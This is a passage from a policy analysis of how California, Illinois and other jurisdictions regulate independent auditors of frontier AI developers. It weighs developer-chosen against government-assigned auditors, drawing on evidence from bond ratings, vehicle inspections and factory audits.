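At the end of a covered audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report. The report sets out the audit's scope and results, the evidence for them, and measures that would reasonably address each weakness. It also covers whether the company has followed its own safety standards, if these are in scope. The auditor must disclose anything in scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its access. Without this disclosure, readers could mistake a narrow review for a full one, because frontier AI developers can restrict what auditors see, as OpenAI does in its current pilots.

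AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years. If a model caused serious harm in 2033, investigators could examine what an auditor had found in 2029. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a weak audit could go unnoticed for years.

The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, and it must provide a way to submit reports on its website. The auditor's employees are the people most likely to expose a careless audit, and the law forbids auditors from silencing them or retaliating against them. The company under audit also sees the audit report, but it has little reason to complain about a lenient auditor and more reason to complain about a strict one. The agency will therefore have to distinguish misconduct from a client's annoyance at a strict audit.

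A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. An auditor who is off the register cannot lawfully do covered audits.

Accountants must also register, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards, provided that the report addresses the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. These rules make entry easier for accounting firms, which already have written standards and a disciplinary body. However, an accounting license does not show that its holder can test an AI model, so the profession's general duty of competence would have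 to keep unqualified accountants from taking the work.

### Voluntary approval as an IVO

SB 813 adds the test of competence that the register lacks. An auditor that wants the state to designate it as an IVO must show its qualifications, describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to check these claims. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), leaves the agency to write the detailed criteria by January 1, 2028. When writing them, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs or engages people with enough technical expertise, and can manage conflicts of interest.

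The test could therefore be demanding or easy, depending on what the agency writes. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know better than most officials how to test a frontier model, but their employers would be the IVOs' clients and might prefer criteria that are cheap to satisfy. Including engineers from rival companies helps only partly, since all developers could benefit from lenient auditors.

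The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest;
- poor documentation;
- lapses in cybersecurity;
- other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

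All of these concern the IVO's own conduct. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO could lose its federal license because a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe. California's approach is fairer to a careful auditor who meets an unforeseeable problem, but it requires the agency to judge the quality of the auditor's work.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The law does not require IVOs to include the results of individual audits, so legislators may learn little from these reports about whether IVOs find serious problems.

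Under SB 813, a registered auditor without the IVO credential can do the same covered audits as an IVO, and nobody has to hire an IVO. Auditors will therefore seek the credential mainly if clients, insurers or courts come to value it. A later law could also make it compulsory, which would give an advantage to auditors that already had it.

### What a developer gains from an audit

SB 813 expressly does not require a company to have an audit before developing, deploying or operating AI in California. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The meaning of that phrase is unclear, as a law-firm analysis on Mondaq notes, but it suggests that a court might count the audit in the company's favor.

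The audit could also hurt the company. The provision applies to a completed audit whether or not the results were good. A developer could use the audit to show that it invited scrutiny, but the plaintiff could then show that the auditor found the weakness that caused the harm and the developer didn't fix it. A company that expects bad findings might decide that it is safer not to have an audit.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. They would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models. Suppose that an AI agent wrecks a factory's machinery and the factory's owner sues the developer. The legal effect of certification would have changed from one version to the next:

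| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | What it would mean for the factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | Affirmative defense | The developer could defeat the claim by proving that the model had a certificate at the time |
| Amended version | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The owner would have to produce evidence that the developer was careless |
| Enacted law | Relevant but not conclusive | The court would weigh the audit with the other evidence |

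Under the early version, a certificate could have defeated a lawsuit, so developers would have wanted one and had a strong reason to look for the auditor most likely to grant it. The enacted law gives them less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire any auditor. California's choice seems sensible while the criteria for IVOs do not yet exist, because under the early version victims could have lost their claims when an untested certifier made a mistake.

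The benefit also seems to depend on which standard the auditor followed, not on whether the auditor was an IVO, so a developer might get it through an audit by an ordinary registered auditor. Neither California law gives auditors the kind of immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give federal license holders.

### Newsom brings the dates forward

On September 18, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which followed the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The order requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must also complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, which is 13 months early. The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors may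 have about a year of voluntary registration.

These earlier dates are less secure than the statutory ones because Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order. If he did, the agency would have until January 2028 to write its criteria and until January 2029 to open the register.

The order also asked a group of experts to consider changes to state law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals:

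- Frontier developers would have to embed an IVO in their labs to conduct regular audits.
- Developers would have to have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis.
- Developers would have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

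### What the expert group recommended

The Government Operations Agency completed its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 16, and Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised the agency. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Rob Reich of Stanford once advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman held White House technology posts.

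The report recommends compulsory outside verification. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would be tested independently throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Under AB 1405, by contrast, an auditor has to give its report only to the company.

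The proposal for state standards departs from an idea in Newsom's order, which suggested letting an IVO decide whether a standard was adequate. A developer could then have looked for an IVO with low standards. If the state sets the standard, IVOs can differ only in how they test for it. This leaves some room for leniency, since one test of a safeguard may be much easier than another. The state would also have to keep up with a fast-moving technology, a job that supporters of IVOs would rather leave to private auditors.

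Newsom's summary of the main proposals does not include stationing IVOs in developers' labs. Continuous assessment might require something close to that, because an auditor who visits once a year cannot follow a model through training. But auditors could also have remote access to models and logs, which would keep them more distant from the staff they assess.

The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire the auditors directly. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* links this suggestion to testimony by Rif Saurous of METR, who told the California Senate in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

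Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive without paying for any auditing. If it were a percentage of the fee, a developer that ordered a more thorough audit would also pay more to the state. The effect would be small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a levy on revenue or computing power would avoid it.

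The recommendations have no legal force, and state legislators cannot introduce bills until they return to Sacramento on December 7. Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention auditors in that pledge. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation.

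The experts limited their report to catastrophic risk, so it does not address discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. They argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms later. Some procedures would carry over, such as applications, conflict-of-interest checks and discipline, but an expert on biological weapons may know little about biased hiring software.

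### Illinois requires audits first

Illinois already has the audit mandate that California's experts want. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026, and requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It also sets rules on auditors' access and on how audit results are retained and published. Developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model.

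The law has no license, register or disciplinary body for auditors. A developer could therefore hire a lenient firm with little experience of frontier AI, and no state body would be responsible for stopping it from auditing another developer the next year. A poor audit may be worse than none if the public takes it as proof that a company is safe. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audits have a similar weakness.

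The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But fear for its reputation didn't stop the firm from approving those accounts. States also license accountants, whereas Illinois would rely heavily on reputation to discipline AI auditors.

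Requiring audits before licensing auditors is still defensible. A license needs an entry test, and nobody has much experience of what a good frontier audit looks like. If Illinois had waited for a reliable test, developers might have gone unaudited for years. Annual audits will give audit firms a reason to hire and train people, and the published results will let outsiders compare the firms' work. Illinois could then write a test based on what competent auditors do.

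The delay until 2028 also helps, because California should have published its IVO criteria by then. A developer that wants a credible audit in Illinois could then choose a firm with the California credential. But Illinois does not require this, and the developers that most need a strict auditor may be the least likely to look for one. Audit firms that win clients under loose rules may also oppose a demanding test later.

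Congress could undo the mandate before it has much effect, because the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state audit obligations of this kind. The Act would probably also block the compulsory verification that California's experts recommend, but it would probably leave in place the state's current register and IVO credential, which impose no duty on developers.

### A study, a pilot and New York

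Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the IVO model and recommend legislation to license such organizations under an existing or new state agency. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition thinks Virginia could attract new IVOs because of the large technology industry around Washington. Studying the model first also lets Virginia learn from California's criteria. But if every state writes its own criteria, a small auditor might have to apply for several licenses to do much the same work.

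Connecticut has a pilot under which it may approve up to five IVOs. The limit would let officials watch each organization closely and end the pilot without disrupting a large industry. It would also restrict developers' choice, and could shut out a good applicant that applied after the places were filled. Results from so few organizations may reflect those particular IVOs more than the model in general.

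New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor, and it creates no license or register for auditors.

### California and Illinois compared

| Scheme | Audit compulsory? | Entry test for auditors | Who picks the auditor | Who can remove an auditor | Start date |
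|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California register (AB 1405) | No | None, only filings and a fee | The company | Government Operations Agency; the Board of Accountancy investigates accountants | Register due by December 1, 2027; compulsory for auditors from January 1, 2029 |
| California IVO credential (SB 813) | No | Expertise and independence, under criteria the agency has yet to write | The company | Government Operations Agency, by suspending or ending the designation | Criteria due by May 1, 2027 |
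| California experts' proposal | Yes, continuous | State license | The developer, or possibly the state | The state, by revoking the license | None; needs new legislation |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, annual | No license or registration | The developer | No dedicated body | 2028 |

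## What happens when the developer picks its auditor

California, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all chosen to let a company pick its own auditor. Supporters expect competition to make audits cheaper and keep their methods current. Critics expect auditors to compete by being lenient. AI audits are too new to provide much evidence, so most of it comes from bond ratings, vehicle inspections and factory audits, where the party being examined has often hired the examiner.

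### The case for company choice

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the fullest argument for letting companies choose their auditors. Hadfield later advised California on its November report, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. Hadfield and Clark see two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Industry can keep up, but then private companies decide questions that belong to voters, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress.

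Their solution is for the government to decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators, who develop the methods for achieving them. Every company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might then search driving data for risky behavior, while another might alter the cars' software. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could revoke the regulator's license if there were too many. Private regulators would therefore compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver.

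Hadfield and Clark hope the resulting market will attract investment. They doubt that governments can recruit enough top engineers, or that public employees have much incentive to invent new ways of regulating. They would like engineers who build AI systems to start venture-funded companies to check those systems. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, which would give it more clients and spare developers a different examination in each country.

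*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on this scheme but makes it voluntary. Dean Ball wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. Under his plan, a developer can ask a licensed private body to certify that it meets the body's safety and security standards, and the body audits the developer once a year. In return, victims cannot sue the developer for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Several bodies would compete, and some might specialize, for instance in models that anyone can download.

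Ball expects developers to look for the most lenient certifier. His remedy is that if the government revokes a certifier's license, every developer it certified loses its legal protection. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could end its own protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to use it in a small market. If one certifier covered half of the frontier developers, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits. The remedy would also do little under current American proposals. California dropped the liability shield from SB 813, and the FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the IVO rather than the developer, so a developer whose IVO lost its license would mainly have to find another.

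The argument for regulatory markets is strongest where the government can count outcomes. Car accidents are frequent enough to reveal which regulators are doing badly, but a biological attack that depended on an AI model might happen once or never. For this danger, Hadfield and Clark would rely on a group of experts instead of an accident rate. The experts would license firms whose testing warrants "high confidence" that a model resists attempts to misuse it, and would decide what counts as high confidence. They would have no results to check the firms' methods against, so a firm with weak methods might keep its license for years.

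Supervising auditors instead of developers would also save officials less work in frontier AI than Hadfield and Clark expect. They suggest that a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But so few companies would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act that there might be as many auditors to supervise as there are developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers would struggle to support competing regulators.

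### When leniency pays

The IVO model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents this separation as a strength. But when the developer chooses its auditor, it is still the auditor's customer, and an auditor that finds a serious weakness must consider how reporting it will affect that relationship.

A simple inequality shows when an auditor gains financially from being lenient. Let V be the value of keeping the client, r the added chance of losing it after a harsh report, q the chance that a lenient report comes to light, and L the auditor's loss if it does. Leniency pays when:

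rV > qL

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from one developer and values a dollar received next year at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). Its future profits from the client are worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), or $18 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected 0.5 × 18, or $9 million. If being caught going easy on the developer would cost it $60 million, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 9 ÷ 60, or 15 percent.

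The number of clients matters more than the size of the fee. Suppose that an auditor has n equally valuable clients and would lose all of them, but nothing else, if its leniency toward one came to light. Then L equals nV. The value of a client cancels out, and leniency pays when q is below r ÷ n. With r still at 50 percent, the thresholds are:

| Number of equal clients | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
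|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.5% |

Paying more to a frontier AI auditor with one or two clients would not help, because a larger fee raises both sides of the inequality equally.

Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, since that keeps prices down. But easy switching also raises r, because a developer can readily leave an auditor whose report it dislikes. A government could limit this by making developers keep an auditor for a fixed term or publicly explain why they dismissed one. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardized terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

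Making audits compulsory could increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient. A developer that volunteers for an audit may want to learn something or earn credibility, and a strict auditor helps with both. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when they seek an assessment only to satisfy the law. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, so METR's candid reviews may be a poor guide to how auditors would behave when reluctant developers hire them.

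### Shopping among honest auditors

Letting a developer choose its auditor can bias audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and that any competent auditor has a 20 percent chance of missing this. If the developer can consult three auditors and use only the most favorable opinion, the chance that at least one misses the problem is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, assuming their mistakes are independent. If the auditors all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same things, and consulting several will help the developer less.

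Economists developed the idea of ratings shopping to explain inflated credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller that sees several unbiased ratings and publishes only the best. The seller gains little by shopping when assets are simple, because the ratings are similar. As assets become more complex, the ratings differ more and the published ones become too favorable. Adding agencies makes the problem worse because the seller has more ratings to choose from. Frontier models are complex and audit methods are immature, so competent AI auditors will probably disagree often.

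*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), models a market in which credit rating agencies may deliberately understate risk to win business and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it helps sellers shop for favorable ratings. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and when failures that would damage the agencies' reputations are unlikely. Both conditions could hold for AI audits, because the public will often see only a redacted report or a summary, and catastrophes are rare.

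The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would stop a developer from withholding a finished report and commissioning another. But before hiring an IVO, the developer could still compare IVOs' methods and past reports and ask each how it would approach the work.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warned in October 2026 that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but the two main American agencies switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. In the four years between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

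Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's, since both agencies rated the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

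But the higher ratings may also have been more informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switches and finds that more optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher future profits. Those agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. The paper suggests this is because a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information.

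This is the best evidence for letting developers choose their auditors, because AI auditors need private information above all. But a law can also give auditors access to that information, as the FRONTIER Act would, and the government could give the same access rights to an auditor the developer did not choose. The developer's staff might speak less freely to an unwelcome auditor, but they might also be guarded with any auditor who can publish unfavorable findings, even one the developer chose.

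Having someone else pay can introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes a study of investor-paid credit ratings that found signs that the ratings favored the interests of the agency's clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating. Few outsiders have the access or expertise to check an AI audit.

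### Vehicle inspections and factory audits

Vehicle inspections give more direct evidence on the effect of choice than the bond studies, which mostly test the effect of who pays. Where private stations run compulsory emissions tests, the car's owner wants a pass and other people breathe most of the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which is the risk that r represents.

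Areas with many facilities may differ from areas with few, so this comparison cannot prove that competition caused the leniency. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, provides stronger evidence from Chile. It follows the same vehicles and stations over time, using data on more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a new competitor opened, a vehicle's chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly ten percentage points.

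Many of the Chilean markets had few stations, as frontier AI would have few auditors. Stations began misreporting as soon as they had any competition, so having few auditors would not protect against leniency. Barahona and colleagues also found that giving each area to a single operator lowered approval rates and emissions without harming service. Firms could still compete for the right to run an area. Having auditors compete for licenses may therefore be much safer than having them compete for customers.

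A clear numerical limit may not prevent leniency either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* finds that the number of vehicle emissions results drops abruptly at the legal limit, so suspiciously few cars fail narrowly. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. These inspectors can influence a machine's reading, but they have far less discretion than an AI auditor, who decides which tests to run and how hard to push a model.

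Unlike car owners, developers can suffer badly when their own product fails, through lawsuits, a government order or the loss of customers. A developer may therefore want a strict auditor to tell it the truth in private, even if it prefers a mild public report. This makes outright fraud less likely than at a smog-check station, but the auditor could still soften the public report.

Factory audits look more like AI audits, because the auditor examines how an organization behaves. Clothing brands and other buyers use them to check whether their suppliers obey a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the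 supplier before, and when its members had less experience or training.

Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't, so the finding on payment is weaker evidence of causation than the Chilean study. The result for returning teams is a reason for caution about embedded evaluators. A clothing brand has a commercial reason to learn the truth about a factory and enough power to insist on its own auditor. Frontier AI lacks such a buyer, and most of the people a frontier model could harm buy nothing from its developer.

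### A model of private AI auditors

No one has yet observed a market of licensed AI auditors, but *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) simulates one with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. In the main example, auditors that invest catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, and the rest catch none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to develop AI safely or cut corners to move faster. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

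Good auditing costs more, so a good auditor loses one unit of profit per client while a weak one breaks even. The government would like to reward good auditors but cannot tell in advance which ones are good. Auditors and companies gradually copy their highest-earning peers.

Much depends on companies that are safe only if their auditor is good. Suppose that all companies behave this way and the government offers 1.2 units per client. An auditor's profit then depends on the terms of the payment:

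| What the government offers | Good auditor's profit | Weak auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| The same payment to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A payment it takes back if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when they see a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. The auditor then cannot recover the cost of its methods and stops investing in them. Companies become unsafe again, and weak auditors give the public a false sense of safety. Bova and colleagues, who call bounties "Adversarial Incentives", also warn that an auditor might exaggerate faults to collect a bounty, and that hostility between auditors and companies could make it harder for them to agree on risks.

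Taking payments back, a scheme called "Vigilant Incentives", works better. Auditors lose their payment when the government discovers that their clients are unsafe, so good auditors, whose clients are safe, keep it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing, which is one unit here. But the scheme does not make every auditor good. If companies become safe regardless of who audits them, weak auditors also keep their payment and earn more than good ones. Auditors then grow complacent, and some companies start cutting corners again.

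These results give only limited support to company choice. The model leaves out competition for clients, so it can't show whether developers would reward leniency. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to auditors likely to judge them favorably, which would raise the payment needed to keep good auditors in business. The government also needs enough expertise to notice what the auditors miss, and a government with that expertise already has much of the knowledge that private auditors were meant to supply.

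The benefits also depended on the number of AI companies. They weakened when that number fell to about ten, and the FRONTIER Act would probably cover fewer companies than that. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to about ten made no difference to the results.

### What could keep a chosen auditor strict

Supporters of company choice can argue that other pressures might outweigh an auditor's temptation to be lenient. Reputation, lawsuits and the threat of losing a license all increase L, the auditor's loss if its leniency is exposed. Letting independent directors choose the auditor would reduce r, the risk of losing the client.

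*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* reports that several studies have found that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. It also summarizes the usual defense of the agencies, which is that a reputation investors trust is worth more to an agency than any single fee. After the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's employees testified that the company's culture had changed once it sold shares to the public. They alleged that pressure for revenue and market share led staff to trade the company's reputation for short-term profit.

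Reputation should be an even weaker check on auditors in frontier AI. An agency that rates thousands of bonds builds up a record that investors can compare with actual defaults, but an auditor with two clients may go years without any event that shows whether it was right. The public may also admire a strict auditor whom developers avoid. Reputation should be a stronger check on a large accounting or testing firm, because a scandal could drive away clients of its other businesses, though that risk did not make Arthur Andersen careful enough with Enron. Bova and colleagues warn that if auditors gain their reputation by catching unsafe companies, this acts as a bounty and could discourage investment in the same way.

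Liability would make an auditor pay for harm it helped cause. Hadfield and Clark cite the rating agencies as a warning, because before 2008 the agencies had protection from liability for mistaken ratings and no formal government oversight. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs similar protection, though it would at least place them under supervision.

However, an auditor can't lose more in a lawsuit than it has. In the $18 million example, suppose the auditor has one client and $2 million in the bank. It has at most $20 million to lose, however much damage the model does, so leniency is profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 9 ÷ 20, or 45 percent.

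Insurance could cover larger claims, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack the loss data to set prices. The think tank also wants Congress to prepare federal support for catastrophic losses that would hit many insured companies at once, which private insurers could not absorb. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, would require auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance only if the market is mature enough to offer it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers with their own money at stake would assess the risk. Both kinds of insurance will be hard to price because there are few developers to share the losses.

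Loss of license is the main threat in both the FRONTIER Act and Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A small market makes this threat weaker and harder to carry out. If only three auditors can assess a frontier developer, revoking one auditor's license could leave the other two without enough staff to take over its clients. Auditors would know this, so they might not take the threat seriously. Hadfield and Clark suggest that rivals could help by exposing a competitor that cheats, but an auditor with no access to the developer's systems would seldom have proof.

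An independent committee of the developer's board, rather than its managers, could choose the auditor. American public companies already do this for financial audits, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires independent directors on the audit committee to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. If AI developers did the same, a manager who wants to release a model on time could not easily dismiss an auditor who objects. The White House Accord also relies on a board committee for oversight, but it does not require the committee to choose the auditor.

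This safeguard suits a small market better than the other safeguards do, because it works inside each company and doesn't depend on how many clients an auditor has. If it cut r from 50 to 10 percent in the $60 million example, leniency would be profitable only if the chance of exposure were below 3 percent. However, directors rely on managers for much of their information, and they owe their duties mainly to the company. Shareholders need accurate accounts, so an audit committee that serves them has reason to want a strict financial auditor. But a catastrophe could harm millions of people who own no shares, and directors who consider only the company's losses may accept a more lenient auditor than those people would.

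## How government assignment and random assignment would work

Independent directors still work for the company, so letting them pick the auditor only partly solves the problem. Under government assignment, a public body picks the auditor instead. The auditor cannot lose its client over a harsh report, so r in the leniency inequality falls to zero. But the auditor may still want to please the public body, which creates other risks.

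Regulators in India, South Korea and Britain have assigned auditors in other fields. For frontier AI, assignment exists mainly in proposals and in a European law that officials do not appear to have used yet.

### Who proposes assignment for AI

Anthropic (2026), one of the developers that would face these audits, suggests in its June *Advanced AI Framework* how government agencies could counter evaluator shopping. Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

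The lottery is an optional addition to Anthropic's basic scheme, in which each covered developer would regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator, apparently of its own choosing. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic does not define a high-stakes case, which might involve a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or a developer that has just had a serious incident. If a law left the term undefined, officials could use the lottery against companies they disliked.

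Anthropic's scheme covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic would almost certainly be covered, which makes the proposal more credible, since a company that wanted a lenient auditor would do better to keep choosing its own. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators for now, and a lottery could help it commercially if its rivals would otherwise hire more lenient auditors.

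Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a more detailed plan in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) divides the work into five risk domains: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. Private auditors would enter each domain gradually:

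| Phase | Who examines the developer in each domain |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and a private auditor that the developer picks |
| Three | A private auditor that the developer picks and another that the government assigns |

ARI would start with government examiners because it believes no healthy market of private auditors exists. Work would move to private auditors only in domains where the regulator certified that enough were available. Even then, private auditors would check only whether a developer follows its safety framework. The government would always judge whether the framework is adequate, and would keep doing some examinations in every domain. ARI does not specify whether the government would assign the second auditor by lottery or by judgment.

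Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest creating a pool of auditors and assigning audits according to the auditors' expertise. They compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. Frontier AI arguably has all four features. But the comparison describes how governments divide the work between public and private bodies and does not measure whether audits succeed, so it is only weak evidence for assignment.

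California's expert group also suggested in November that the state consider assigning evaluations, but the public accounts of its report describe no procedure.

### The European Commission's power to appoint experts

EU law already allows a public body to pick the examiner. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge whether the company obeys the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 provides for occasional investigations, whereas Illinois will require an audit every year.

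*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, gives the European Commission several ways to find experts, none of which involves a lottery. It can issue an open call to build a standing list, then appoint people from that list without another selection. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must consider:

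- any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company;
- earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other AI provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can treat a brief unpaid project differently from a large consulting deal. Experts must also declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the appointment. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one, because the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

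The experts could see far more than OpenAI's current evaluators can. The Commission can demand all the access the developer's employees have, along with source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

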